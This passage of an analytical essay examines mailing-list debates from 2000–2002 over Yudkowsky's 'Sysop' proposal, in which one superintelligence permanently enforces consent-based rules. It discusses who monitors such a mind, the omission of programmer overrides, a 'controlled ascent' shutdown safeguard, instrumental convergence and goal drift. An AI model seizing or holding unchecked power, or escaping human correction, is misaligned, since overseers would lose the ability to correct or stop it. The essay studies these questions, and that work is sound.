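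Robert Bradbury, another list member, asked whether copies would have the right to reproduce. Yudkowsky answered that they would if they had the units to spare, but that creating someone who wants children and giving him only one unit would probably count as child abuse. He suggested that a copy with the urge to reproduce should get perhaps either 1,000 units or a thousandth of the creator's holdings. If the minimum were 1,000 units, the founder with 1,000 units could not create such a copy, because he needs to keep one unit himself.

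If the minimum were a thousandth of the creator's holdings, the gifts could shrink quickly. Someone with a billion units could give a child a million, the child could give a grandchild 1,000, and the grandchild could give a great-grandchild one. The great-grandchild could not have children without acquiring more. The rule protects the first generation much better than the third, so Yudkowsky would probably need the fixed minimum as well.

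He expected these limits to be very loose in practice. He guessed that the Solar System holds "billions if not quadrillions" of units for each person alive in 2001. If each person had a billion, humanity could grow to about 6 × 10^18 citizens. But someone who doubled every tenth of a second would use up a billion units after 30 doublings, in about three seconds.

By the same guess, a unit would weigh about 330 tonnes if a share contained a quadrillion units, and about 330 million tonnes if it contained a billion. Either is a lot of matter for one mind, since Yudkowsky credited a one-kilogram nanocomputer with thousands of times the power of a human brain. The minimum has to be large because it must provide in advance for a very long life, including room for all its memories.

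He thought the unit might become a currency, worth about as much to its users as a dollar was in 2001. He does not say whether a citizen could sell or gamble away their last unit, which would determine whether the minimum protects people for life or only at their creation. He would drop the scheme if computing resources turned out to be practically unlimited. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he says he includes it only to show that the problem of copying can be solved.

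### Unix Reality and ontotechnology

By December 2001 some list members disliked even the name. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, proposed alternatives such as "Custodian" and "Steward", and said the idea was rather offensive whatever it was called. Yudkowsky answered on SL4 and forwarded his answer to the Extropians list on 6 December. He objected that most of Broderick's words imply political or moral authority over people, which prejudges the matter. He was willing to consider only "Protector", because it does not specify how or why anyone is protecting anything.

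He again blamed people's distrust of a Sysop on their experience of evolved minds. A superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be "just as solid and impartial as physical law". It would have no interest in anyone's sex life, for example, so a secret meeting would be as private as if it took place in another solar system, except that nobody else could interfere either.

Yudkowsky compared the Sysop with two alternatives to separate the protection from the fear of minds. One was Worley's Unix Scenario, or "Unix Reality", named after the operating system whose most powerful account is called "root". In this scenario, root is not conscious, and the world's low-level rules provide the protection. The other was Michael Anissimov's "ontotechnology". As Yudkowsky described it, the first Friendly superintelligence changes the laws of physics early on, and the protection is part of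 nature from then on. Yudkowsky asked what difference it would make to anyone which of the three kept them safe, "except to human psychology".

He thought Unix Reality had a psychological advantage, because people see rules in it but no ruler. He also thought it less plausible, but did not say why in that message. An exchange from March 2000 suggests one reason. When sayke asked for "a very dumb sysop", a simple program to manage uploads, Yudkowsky answered that it was probably not technologically possible. He said that even a program as simple as Eurisko, an early AI system that could revise its own rules, had held together mostly because it modified itself.

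Consent makes the mindless version even harder to achieve. A surgeon and an attacker can do the same thing to an eye with a laser, and the difference is whether the patient understood and agreed to it. A law of physics that permitted one and blocked the other would have to depend on the contents of people's minds. Any system that could make this distinction reliably for every kind of mind would probably need a good deal of intelligence, even if it weren't called root. Ontotechnology has the same problem, and it also assumes that the laws of physics can be changed.

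A Sysop would most resemble a physical law in its impartiality, since a well-built one might favour nobody. The comparison is weaker on permanence, because a Sysop could change its mind. In March 2001 Yudkowsky said that under enough pressure a Sysop would stop being one and become a Friendly superintelligence that had rejected the idea. People could then leave in a lifeboat free of its control, though this might allow torture to exist again. An arrangement that can end for good reasons is probably better than one that can never end, but its citizens would have to rely on a mind's judgement, which physical laws don't require.

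### Accidents

A permission layer can refuse instructions, but it cannot stop an earthquake that way. In December 2001 Atkins and another SL4 member, Jeff Bone, argued about whether a Sysop could protect people from accidents too. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, cited an actuary's estimate that people who never aged, fell ill or met with deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average before an accident killed them. He added that nearly everyone would be dead by 1,200. His general point that accidents would still limit lifespans holds, although the two figures do not quite fit together, since with a constant yearly risk about 13 percent of people would still be alive at 1,200.

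Atkins thought a superintelligence could predict earthquakes, if necessary by simulating the whole planet on a computer made from a small piece of it, but would more likely just prevent them. He considered surprises from outside the Solar System the only real threat. If the Sysop found a danger it could not save people from, it would probably tell them and let them decide what to do.

Bone replied that a warning is useful only if it comes early enough, which requires detailed simulation, and physics limits how accurate any simulation can be. He listed dangers that might defeat the Sysop, including a nearby supernova and the collapse of the vacuum into a more stable state. He admitted that most of his examples were probably fantasy, but expected that whole classes of risk existed that nobody had thought of. Vacuum collapse supports his point well because physicists expect it to spread at nearly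 the speed of light, so no warning could get far ahead of it.

Atkins's best reply was that a Sysop does not have to be perfect. He said that preventing 99.999 percent of bad events was a worthy goal, and that even 10 percent would be worth having. By Bone's figure, a 10 percent cut in the accident rate would raise the average lifespan from 600 years to about 667, and a 99.999 percent cut would raise it to 60 million. Even so, any constant risk above zero kills everyone eventually, which is why Bone called completely eliminating involuntary risk a "quixotic" aim, though he did not object to reducing it.

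How much risk remains under a Sysop depends on its design. Bone pointed out that a civilisation running on one world-sized computer could lose everything in a single disaster, while one spread over a swarm of independent machines probably would not. The copies that Atkins had proposed in August for keeping watch over a growing territory could also protect against such a loss. Backups of individual people would help too, and Bone wondered how much physical death would matter to anyone who had them.

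### What Yudkowsky specified and what he left open

The programmers were meant to build very little of this into the AI. They would supply a concern for people's volition and the ability to reason about it, and the superintelligence would work out the rest, including who counts as a citizen and how large the minimum holding should be. Yudkowsky prefaced his answers to Bradbury about copies and minimum holdings with "Bear in mind that I am not a Sysop" and called them his best guesses about the outcome.

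When Yudkowsky wanted to specify a mechanism, he gave far more engineering detail than appears anywhere in his account of the Sysop. *Creating Friendly AI*, for example, includes a safeguard called "controlled ascent", meant to slow a young AI down before a hard takeoff so that its programmers can catch up. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If 50,000 accumulate without a programmer confirming that everything still looks right, the AI stops trying to improve and calls for help. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. If it has not done so by 51,050, separate code shuts it down. He called the programmed version makeshift, because an AI that could examine all its own code would have to agree with the reason for stopping.

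In December 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the Sysop Scenario was useful because it let people say that they knew of no unsolvable problem between themselves and the Singularity. If one workable arrangement exists, a superintelligence can presumably find it or something better. By that reasoning, the details of the scenario can be wrong, but the outline still has to work, and it depends on a mind that can tell consent from coercion in every case. When a correspondent called Emlyn complained in March 2001 that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far one expected it to "make these decisions correctly".

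## Objections from liberty and the hard cases of consent

Some people on the lists would have rejected even a Sysop that made every decision correctly, because they objected to the enforcement itself. Worley began this argument on 15 March 2001, in reply to a message from Yudkowsky in a different thread. That thread shared its title with *How To Live In A Simulation*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson (2001) that advised people who might be living in a simulation to care less about others and live more for today. There, Bradbury asked how anyone could know or enforce what other people did with their computronium. Yudkowsky answered that they would own it but control it through the Sysop's interface.

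Worley objected most to the Sysop telling him what he could not do with computronium that his own nanobots had made. He blamed most of history's problems on people trying to control resources that belonged to someone else. He also thought that anarchy gives the best results, and that the usual objection to it, that people are too stupid and too slow, would not apply to superintelligences. As he saw it, people had to choose between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely in a cage, and he chose freedom. He added that either would be better than the present, which he described as a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

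Yudkowsky could answer the part of this complaint that is about losing options by showing that nobody should have those options. The part about needing permission is harder to answer. Suppose a slave has a master so kind that he never gives an order the slave dislikes. The slave does as he pleases all his life, but most people would still say he is not free, because he needs another man's permission for everything. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, and count it as a loss of liberty even if the master never interferes. A Sysop's citizen would be in a similar position. He might never want to break the rule against harming others, and might never see an error message. But he would have each of his options by permission of one mind that he could not resist, outvote or escape, which on this view is degrading even if the rule is harmless.

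A version of this objection came up in August 2001, in a thread about whether a libertarian society is possible. A poster signing as "Reason" thought it was not, because somebody would have to coerce the people who wanted a different system. Atkins answered that the Sysop Scenario would not force anyone to modify their mind or live as a libertarian. Reason then asked what would happen if a group used its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and set up a tyranny. The Sysop could stop them only by force, and Reason did not think a society was free if its members could not destroy it.

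Atkins replied, "The only thing causing the coercion is your attempt to coerce someone else." He added that people could still get rid of the Sysop if they convinced it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. The first reply works against would-be tyrants, but not against people who want to remove the Sysop so that they can govern themselves. They would have to rely on the second, and would remain under the Sysop's rule until they convinced it. This gives them less power than Americans have under the United States Constitution, to which Atkins had compared the Sysop, because Americans can amend the Constitution by agreeing among themselves.

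### The exchange of June 2002

On the Extropians list on 8 June 2002, Leitl charged that a very small group would write whatever it regarded as consensus into a runaway AI, and so enforce it through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. He said that any personal influence over humanity's entire future is undue, and that Friendly AI was partly an attempt to avoid such influence. He also warned that even a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could make moral errors, or might have no right to impose its view on the rest.

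Leitl still saw an advantage in consensus, because none of the people enforcing it is omnipotent. He did not want to see "a manmade god make a moral error of any magnitude". Neither did Yudkowsky, but he denied that the number of enforcers mattered. He wrote that a moral system is the same whether one mind or many carry it out, and that the difficulty is working out what moral systems are made of.

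The next day Leitl said that Yudkowsky had missed his point. He objected chiefly to the enforcement, not the exact rules, and held that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil" whatever the nature of the deity in charge. He thought an informal consensus was valuable because it adapts, and that an "iron fist" enforcing a fixed one would lead to stagnation. He was much less troubled by a future in which those who refused to upload became "godfood". He admitted that it would probably cause real casualties, but argued that people would have made an informed choice and nobody would have forced them. Yudkowsky had already called that a defensible moral position, though a strongly negative scenario.

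Leitl accepted some uses of force. He wanted a ban on research that could set off a runaway AI, and said he would respond to an AI about to take off only with an emergency shutdown or high explosive, followed by a report to the "Turing police". People can evade or resist ordinary police, but not a Sysop. This makes a ban easier to accept, but also a poor defence against a danger that a single evader could create. Yudkowsky expected a ban to slow universities and nonprofits first, then companies, and armies and rogue states last. He called enforcement the crux, while Leitl treated it as a separate issue to be dealt with later.

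Yudkowsky answered the charge of intrinsic evil by asking, "Are the laws of physics intrinsically evil?" Modern societies outlaw slavery with threats of punishment, which work imperfectly, and he could not see why it would be worse to make slavery impossible at the hardware level. He also saw no moral difference between giving a gunman an error message and threatening him with life in prison, except that the error message works better and involves no threat of retribution. He conceded that Leitl might be right, but he argued that if Leitl could see the evil and thought other people ought to see it, a Friendly AI should be able to see it too. He also regretted having brought up the Sysop, which he said he had already stopped talking about.

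### How far the comparison with physics goes

Yudkowsky is right that making an action impossible is not evil in itself. A man snowed into his house has the same options as a man whose neighbour has locked him in, but only the second can complain that somebody has wronged him. Leitl, however, objected to a party that controls everyone, and the laws of physics involve no such party.

Physical laws also involve no judgement about consent. Gravity pulls just as hard on a skydiver as on someone a murderer has pushed out of the plane. A Sysop would let the skydiver jump and save the person who was pushed, because it had decided that only the skydiver had agreed to fall. Anyone who thinks it decided wrongly can reasonably ask what gives it the right to decide, a question that makes no sense for gravity. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2001 that a superintelligence's motives could be as impartial as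 physical law, but an impartial Sysop would still have to judge who had consented.

The slavery example is better because it compares two ways of stopping people. Suppose someone invented a device that opened every chain as soon as a slaveholder closed it. The device would serve the same purpose as a law against slavery, but without prisons and without leaving anyone enslaved. It is hard to see whom it would wrong. If absolute enforcement were intrinsically evil, the device would be evil too, so Leitl's claim seems too strong as he stated it.

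Slavery is also the best example for Leitl's side. Before the Civil War, United States law required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and many people broke that law to hide them. If someone had been able to enforce that law at the hardware level, nobody could have escaped or helped others escape. Perfect enforcement strengthens the effects of a rule, whether the rule is good or bad. Leitl's worry about stagnation is related, because people sometimes discover that a rule is bad by watching others disobey it.

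Yudkowsky answered that the AI would examine its programmers' moral opinions, work out the process that produced them, and adopt that process rather than a fixed consensus, so its views could keep improving. That would help if the process consists mainly of argument. But if resistance and disobedience are essential to how societies improve their morals, a Sysop would have to do without them or imitate their results by thinking.

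Yudkowsky conceded a lot to the fear of control by rejecting one of the two ways Leitl had described to enforce a rule. A hard block stops the action when someone attempts it. A soft block adjusts the person's mind beforehand, so that he never thinks of poking his neighbour's eye out. Leitl said the difference did not matter for his argument. In May 2002 Yudkowsky called the soft kind "pure evil and grossly unnecessary" and a reason to give up the scenario, and in June he said that the hard kind seemed fine to him. Under a hard block a person can still form a cruel intention, try to act on it, and be to blame for trying. That meets part of the charge of degradation, because it leaves people's characters to them, but they still live by the Sysop's permission.

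### The Standing Challenge

Yudkowsky had tried to settle the matter in March 2001 with his "Standing Challenge", which Fehlinger quotes in full. Critics had to name one concrete thing that a person should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. Intangible qualities did not count, including "having nanobots fully under my control", which was more or less what Worley had asked for. Critics had to say specifically what they wanted to do with the nanobots. Yudkowsky concluded that "no decrement of freedom is involved".

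The challenge is useful because it makes people say what they are afraid of losing. It also treats freedom as a list of acts, and counts only those a person *should* be able to do. Nobody can win if the Sysop works as described, because Yudkowsky can answer that nobody should be able to do a harmful act and that the Sysop would allow a harmless one. In December 2001, Bone made a similar complaint about Friendliness in general, calling the arguments for it tautological.

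By ruling out control as an answer, Yudkowsky also rules out the complaint of a slave with a kind master. The slave cannot name anything his master forbids. If he still thinks he is unfree, he believes that freedom depends partly on who could stop him. In his challenge, Yudkowsky assumes that this belief is false without arguing against it.

One case may meet the challenge, since it is concrete and everyone involved consents. Two friends might want to live within each other's power, so that each has to trust the other and can find out whether the trust was deserved. They could do this only if the Sysop let them waive its protection and then did not step in when one betrayed the other. Whole communities could then sign away their protection and live under rulers who mistreat them, but a Sysop that refused such waivers would be protecting people against their will, which it was supposed never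 to do. Yudkowsky's rule about consent seems to favour allowing the waiver, at least while both friends continue to agree, but a betrayed friend would presumably withdraw consent at once.

Citizens might also lose resources to the Sysop. In May 2002 Leitl argued that it would have to model the whole world to foresee the consequences of each action, and estimated offhand that this would take at least about 90 percent of all available resources. Yudkowsky doubted the reasoning but accepted the figure for the sake of argument. Citizens would then have perhaps 10^51 bytes instead of 10^52, which he thought would feel more like a 2 percent loss than a 90 percent one. He did not explain the 2 percent, but 51 is about 98 percent of 52, so he seems to have assumed that the value of memory grows with its logarithm. That may be true of most people's happiness, but a citizen whose project needed half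 of his original share could no longer carry it out.

Yudkowsky's best defence was to compare the Sysop with the alternative. In the world he took Leitl to be proposing, everyone would have to seize matter and expand as fast as possible, then spend every minute on defence. He suspected that people feel far freer when others cannot threaten their lives. In June he added that society and physics already left him far fewer choices than he would have inside a Friendly "singleton", a single agent in overall control. He also thought that if several minds had unrestricted access to the hardware, the social rules needed to keep the peace might be harsher than a Sysop's.

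This also weakens the argument from domination. Without a Sysop, an ordinary person would live at the mercy of every superintelligence nearby, and few of them might be as kind as the master in the example. Someone who objects to living by permission has to show that a realistic alternative exists. Worley's anarchy would be such an alternative only if its members were roughly equal in power.

### Minds in a simulation

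Three correspondents tried to find a concrete case. In Corwin's, as quoted by Yudkowsky, an experimenter would model some minds at or slightly below the human level to settle a minor point in game theory. Most would be hurt in the process, and at the end he would reclaim the matter they ran on, effectively killing them. Corwin asked whether this would produce an error message.

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether Corwin would like to find out that he was only a model in somebody's imagination and therefore had no rights as a citizen. Yudkowsky did not expect the research to suffer from his ban on simulations detailed enough to contain citizens.

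Most people would probably agree that nobody should be able to run the experiment as Corwin described it, so it does not defeat the challenge. But Yudkowsky's question is persuasive only for minds much like Corwin's, and he does not say what happens to those that are "a little less than human level". The Sysop would need to know how much detail turns a model into a person. If it set the level too high, people could torture real victims for science or fun, and if it set the level too low, it would ban harmless programs whose owners would have a legitimate answer to the challenge.

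A related case had come up earlier that day in the thread about simulations. Bradbury quoted Yudkowsky's opinion that humanity was heading for either extermination or Friendliness, and that neither would lead to amoral posthumans simulating whole civilisations. Yudkowsky then described the kind of simulation that the rules might allow. Someone could live as Buffy, the heroine of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, with her outlook and memories, but would have to remember enough of the outside world to keep giving informed consent, because the real Buffy would never agree to being stuck in her horrible world.

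A simulation in which the person knew nothing of the outside world would be allowed only if the simulated personality would consent to it and be willing to take back the original memories afterwards. Yudkowsky thought he was one of the few historical figures who might qualify, because he valued his own life no more than anyone else's and might accept being hurt for a strong enough reason. Everyone around him would have to be a "zombie" that behaved like a person but was not conscious.

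He called this "consent-in-potentia". It is quite different from ordinary consent, because the simulated Yudkowsky has not agreed to anything that he knows of, and nobody is going to ask him. The Sysop would have to predict what he would say if asked, and treat the prediction as permission. That may be reasonable in a case this strange, but once predicted agreement can count as consent, the Sysop cannot apply its rule simply by checking what people have said.

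### A companion built to agree

Bradbury proposed a deliberately unpleasant case in which he would manufacture a conscious girlfriend with a program that took her apart after 24 hours. She would have a built-in memory of having given informed consent to this.

Yudkowsky replied, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." The plan looked "blazingly evil" to him, but he allowed that some loophole might make it acceptable, or even that nothing was wrong with it. He imagined a woman somewhere on Earth who, through natural growth and without coercion or false beliefs, had come to accept being copied, modified, used and destroyed if it made someone else a little happier. Bradbury could then borrow a copy of her, modify it to suit himself and erase it. Yudkowsky thought this would not be wrong, however horrifying people of his own time might find it.

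The case of the imagined woman suggests that valid consent must come from a person's own development and must not rest on force or falsehood. The consent of Bradbury's companion fails this test because she remembers agreeing to something she never agreed to. But he could easily fix this. Suppose he gives her no false memories and instead builds her to want to end after a day. When she wakes up, he asks whether she agrees to this. She understands the question perfectly, says yes, and keeps saying yes until the last minute.

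Someone has now manufactured the wish rather than the memory. By Yudkowsky's test her consent still seems invalid, because she did not grow into the wish. But nobody chooses everything that shapes their wishes. People have a strong desire to live because of evolution, and they get many other desires from parents and teachers, who sometimes instill them on purpose. If a wish were invalid whenever someone else caused it, hardly any consent would count. The Sysop would need to know which kinds of influence are acceptable and how much of each. Yudkowsky's loophole makes this harder, because Bradbury may modify the copy after the original woman has consented. With enough changes it would no longer be a copy of her, and her consent would not cover it.

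Yudkowsky used the phrase "child abuse" again when Bradbury asked about creating people who want children without giving them the resources to have any. In both cases the creator overrides no one's wishes, because the victim does not exist until the creator has finished. If the act is wrong, creators must owe something to the minds they make, such as a decent life or wishes that are good for them to have. That duty may well exist, but it does not follow from respect for volition alone, so a Sysop that enforced it would be enforcing a further moral rule.

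### Leaving

The remaining proposals were about escaping the Sysop. Yudkowsky had ruled out Corwin's starship because it would itself be SysopMatter. Fehlinger asked, more carefully, whether a person could gain direct control of his own computronium by splitting off a separate universe, leaving the Sysop and everyone else behind for good. Fehlinger admitted that the person might only destroy himself with that control. He also asked whether a friend could go with him, and whether all the Sysop's clients could decide unanimously to leave together.

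Yudkowsky replied to Fehlinger's worry that a Sysop might go wrong over an enormous time, which the next section discusses. His lifeboat was only for a catastrophe that broke the Sysop Scenario. At the end of his message, he quoted the three questions about leaving but did not answer them. His other replies suggest that he would have answered no, at least while the scenario was working.

A man who leaves alone and never returns cannot hurt anybody he leaves behind. The reason to stop him is that he might create new minds in his private universe and torture them, as in the hell polis but with a single ruler. The Sysop would be restricting a real person for the sake of people who do not yet exist and may never exist. Taking a willing friend along changes the case little.

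Unanimous departure is the hardest of the three for Yudkowsky. If every citizen wants to leave, the Sysop would override everyone's volition by keeping them and no one's by letting them go. It could justify a refusal only by appealing to future victims, whose wishes it would have to rank above those of the entire living population. Many people would accept some version of that reasoning, for instance when they object to leaving a ruined planet to their descendants, but few would describe acting on it as leaving people alone.

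One compromise is to let people leave if they can guarantee that they will never harm anyone, but Yudkowsky's other commitments make that guarantee hard to provide. If the matter they take with them enforces it, they are still under the permission layer and have not really left. If the Sysop alters their minds so that they will never want to torture anyone, it is using the soft block that Yudkowsky called evil, unless they ask for the alteration themselves. People who volunteer for the alteration could perhaps leave, but anyone who refuses both it and the permission layer could only ask the Sysop to trust them.

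### Whether the rule is neutral

Atkins had said that he would not call the Sysop Scenario "a libertarian or any other society". This is mostly fair as a description of the politics the scenario would permit, but not of its underlying rule, which forbids violating a citizen's volition. Nobody can apply that rule without first knowing who is a citizen, what counts as consent and what belongs to whom.

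Corwin's case shows that the Sysop cannot be neutral about who counts as a citizen. Suppose one man believes that very simple simulated minds can suffer, and his neighbour believes that no program can. If the Sysop protects the simple minds, the neighbour loses the use of his property for no reason he recognises. If it does nothing, it sides with the neighbour, and the first man has to live next to what he considers a torture chamber and cannot intervene.

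Ownership is an even more basic problem. In May 2002 Yudkowsky argued that violations would be easy to detect, because they would require "the manipulation of someone else's private property". This makes the rule practical, but it also protects whatever division of property came first. Suppose Worley's nanobots reach an unclaimed asteroid and turn it into computronium. If matter belongs to whoever first uses it, the asteroid is his, and a Sysop that took it away would be the aggressor. Under Yudkowsky's equal division, the asteroid already belongs to other people, and the Sysop protects them by stopping him. Consent cannot settle the dispute, because whose consent Worley needs depends on who owns the asteroid.

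The property test also has trouble with persuasion. A man's brain is presumably his property, and every conversation alters it a little. If a superintelligence talks him into giving away everything he owns, it has in one sense manipulated his property, even though it only spoke to him. Yudkowsky thought that if an action was too subtle for the Sysop to tell whether it was good or bad for someone, the risk was "your own lookout". That leaves open how the Sysop should treat persuasion that it fully understands but the victim does not. Bradbury's companion raises this question about designed minds, and such a capable persuader would raise it about all other minds too.

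Bone made a more general objection in December 2001. Atkins had said that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible", and Bone thought people might never agree on what that meant. He considered even "safe" a subjective value judgement. He believed safety always has to be traded against liberty, and pointed to what fear was doing to civil liberties after the 11 September attacks.

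Yudkowsky did not think the programmers had to answer these questions. Leitl had assumed they would need to specify Friendliness completely before the AI started. Yudkowsky compared Friendliness to Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians could not prove until the 1990s. Before then, someone could still have referred unambiguously to "the truth value of Fermat's Last Theorem", and an AI could have filled in the answer once it was intelligent enough. In the same way, programmers could point the AI at Friendliness without knowing everything it involved.

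This is a good answer if questions about citizenship and consent have correct answers, as the theorem did. Leitl thought they did not, and said there was no "Single Golden Way" to do morality. Yudkowsky asked whether that was an objective principle or only Leitl's opinion, and why anyone should accept it. If Leitl could give other people a reason to accept it, an AI that had learned how humans judge such reasons could weigh it too. Yudkowsky is right that Leitl could hardly object to an AI hearing his argument. But even an AI that agreed with Leitl completely would have to either let Corwin's simulation run or stop it.

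Yudkowsky most consistently defended impartiality between people. The AI's builders would have no privileged position, and if Leitl were saner than Yudkowsky, the AI would have no special reason to prefer Yudkowsky's opinion. A Sysop could be impartial in this way and still take sides on every question in this section. Ordinary legal systems also take sides on animals, inheritance and the age at which a person can consent. People who lose those disputes can break the law, move abroad or campaign to change it. Under a Sysop they could still campaign, but only the Sysop could change the rule.

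## Objections to one permanent holder of power

If the Sysop alone can change its rules, everyone's future depends on that one mind staying good. Den Otter raised the problem on 13 March 2000, in his first reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that the Sysop could decide at any moment that it had better things to do than look after him, and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He compared the plan to a government scheme to implant everyone with a chip that would watch their behaviour and correct it before they could harm anyone. He expected most people on the list to reject the chip, and asked why the Sysop's greater intelligence would make the same arrangement acceptable.

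Yudkowsky answered that people would be right to reject the chip because corruptible humans would run it. He did not propose a monitor for the Sysop. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought public anxiety about the plan would do more harm than leaving the override out. The builders would have to "get it right the first time", by which he meant building an AI that could tolerate flaws, not a flawless one.

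### Rival powers

Den Otter and sayke preferred a world of several superintelligences, in which fear of retaliation would keep the peace. Den Otter admitted that mutually assured destruction was perhaps "not a very stable system", but thought an evolving Sysop was no more stable.

Deterrence works only if the victim of a surprise attack can still hit back. If an attacker would gain as much from winning as it would lose by being destroyed, it does better to attack whenever the victim has less than an even chance of retaliating. Nuclear states keep that chance high with missile submarines, which an enemy cannot find all at once. Yudkowsky told sayke that deterrence "won't work for nano and it sure won't work for Minds". The next day he told den Otter that the advantage of striking first was only part of the problem, because a contest at the limits of possible technology has "no balancing factors".

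Yudkowsky did not elaborate, but he was probably thinking of growth rates. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still reached a balance, because arsenals took decades to grow. But if two uploads each doubled their abilities every hour and one started six hours earlier, the leader would be 64 times as capable as its rival for as long as both kept doubling. The gap would close only if the leader ran into physical limits, and it could attack before then. This is why Yudkowsky, by 26 March, accepted that a standoff between Powers might be stable but still saw no way to reach one.

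Den Otter had already suggested a way in his message of 13 March. Artificial minds would upload everyone, speed some people up and hold others back until all were roughly equal, and then shut themselves down or merge with the rest. This temporary Sysop would create the balance that rivals could not reach alone. Yudkowsky's general answer to such ideas was that if many free minds could live in peace, the Sysop should be able to see it and "set us all free". That leaves the decision with the Sysop, which den Otter wanted to avoid. But den Otter's plan has a similar weakness, since he admitted that the artificial minds might change before they shut down.

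Den Otter also defended becoming a Power himself, because he thought that a 0.1 percent chance of control was better than none and that with uploading "you know more or less what you can expect". Yudkowsky disputed the second claim. He wrote that a slow upgrade might well make den Otter think like Yudkowsky at some stage, but that he could not predict what would come later. If den Otter could rewrite his emotions before he raised his intelligence, Yudkowsky could not predict the result at all. By the time den Otter gained control, he might therefore have little in common with his original self.

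When sayke asked whether he could be the peace treaty himself, Yudkowsky refused: "You're an agent, not a tool." He could not see sayke's source code, and doubted he would trust it if he could. Yet in the same message he complained that his opponents insisted on seeing the Sysop as a competing agent instead of a powerful tool, and called that distinction "essentially subjective". It is inconsistent to rely on the distinction against sayke but dismiss it when others use it against the Sysop. He could have argued instead that programmers choose a designed mind's first motives, whereas nobody chose sayke's, which is a better argument. But he and den Otter agreed that nobody can coerce an advanced mind, so this advantage lasts only if the mind keeps the motives it was given.

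Yudkowsky also defended his claim that a Sysop had at least a 10 percent chance of working. He argued that a lower estimate would require being more than 90 percent sure either that every advanced mind inevitably develops hostile goals or that nobody can build a mind with stable goals, and that nobody knew enough to be that sure. But uncertainty about these obstacles doesn't guarantee a fair chance of success. If a Sysop needs five independent things to go right, and each has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all five go right is only about 8 percent.

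Den Otter's compromise was to build three to ten AIs and carry out only the commands that most of them approved, a form of voting also used by the computers on airliners and the Space Shuttle. Suppose each AI is independently bad with probability p, and the bad ones vote together. A majority of three is then bad with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p only when p is below 50 percent. If p is 10 percent, voting cuts the risk to 2.8 percent. But at Yudkowsky's guess of a 30 percent chance of success, p is 70 percent, and voting raises the risk to 78 percent.

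Voting also fails when all the voters share a fault. The Space Shuttle's engineers guarded against this by giving a fifth computer separately written software. Yudkowsky's main reply to the suggestion of using several minds was to ask what a designer could do with a group that he could not do with a single mind.

### Whether power corrupts a designed mind

Den Otter suspected that the saying about absolute power corrupting "may not apply just to humans". Yudkowsky's case for a single enforcer depended on the premise that it does apply only to humans. In 2000 he wrote that an all-knowing AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to develop a lust for women.

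*Creating Friendly AI* offers an evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts, under the heading "Observer-Biased Beliefs Evolve in Imperfectly Deceptive Social Organisms". People lie to one another and sometimes get caught, so a man who sincerely believes that he wants power for the good of the tribe is more convincing than one who is pretending. Once he has power, he will leave more descendants if he favours himself and his family. Selection would therefore favour people who sincerely seek power for the good of others and then abuse it for reasons that seem good to them. If this is how corruption arose, a mind that did not evolve has no particular reason to be corruptible.

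Den Otter replied that the same behaviour could arise without evolution. On this argument, a mind must continue to exist to achieve anything, and it is safer the more it controls its surroundings. Other minds reduce that control, so it will rank them by how threatening or useful they are. AI researchers now call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop would want control only to serve people. An AI might destroy humans because they threatened its goal of making shoes, but it would make no sense to destroy them to protect them. He compared this to an operating system, which would not delete every program because it could not trust them.

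This is a good answer to the fear that a Sysop would kill the people it protects, but a weaker one to the fear that it would restrict them more and more, since tighter control might make them safer. It also assumes that the Sysop keeps its original goals. Den Otter worried that a glitch, or some unknown feature of such minds, could make the Sysop drop those goals, and that killing everyone might then serve whatever goal came next. Yudkowsky accepted on 18 March that worries about interference from other supergoals were "legitimate".

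The premise about corruption therefore rules out only the danger that a Sysop would betray the values it once held. A badly designed AI could do as much damage by pursuing its original goals. The premise also applies only to minds built from scratch. An upload would keep its evolved motives, and a system trained on human writing, as today's language models are, might acquire some of them.

Den Otter suggested that "terminal corruption" might be inevitable, which would explain why nobody has seen signs of superintelligence elsewhere in the universe. Yudkowsky answered that inevitable corruption was no more likely than an AI inevitably coming to believe it was a chicken. Three days later, though, he gave the same lack of signs as one of his reasons for not putting the Sysop's chances above 70 percent.

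### Failure over a very long time

Yudkowsky at first told den Otter that if the Sysop did not turn on him "in the first few hours, you're safe forever". Den Otter pointed out that a few hours could be millions of subjective years for such a mind, plenty of time to "mutate beyond recognition". He also thought it almost mathematically certain that the longer something exists, the more chances it has to go wrong. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would soon finish all the reasoning that bears on its basic goals, and that any later revisions would be in "the sixth decimal place".

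Either side could be right mathematically, depending on how the risk of failure changes over time. If the risk stays constant, the Sysop will almost certainly fail eventually. But if it is 10 percent in the first hour and halves every hour after that, the Sysop has about an 81 percent chance of never failing. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting the risk to fall like this was his claim that reasoning about goals comes to an end.

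In March 2001 Fehlinger argued that the Sysop would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever. It would have to be able to out-think any group of its clients, in case they conspired against it, and the clients would want to become more numerous or more intelligent. Even if the Sysop had finished thinking about ethics, each enhancement would be another chance for something to go wrong.

Fehlinger also worried that the Sysop would be more rigid than its clients in one respect, because it would have to remain their protector forever. This reminded him of HAL, the ship's computer that breaks down in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also reminded him of Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which simulated creatures become intelligent enough to explain their world without reference to its makers, and the makers' own universe starts to collapse. Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop started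 "to get a little dotty" and needed a "mid-Eternity course correction".

Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has chosen its role and can give it up. This answers the comparison with HAL, because a Sysop with sound judgement would notice if protecting people in this way became harmful, and would stop. He thought only a disaster like the one in Egan's novel could break the scenario, and he called such a disaster "totally implausible".

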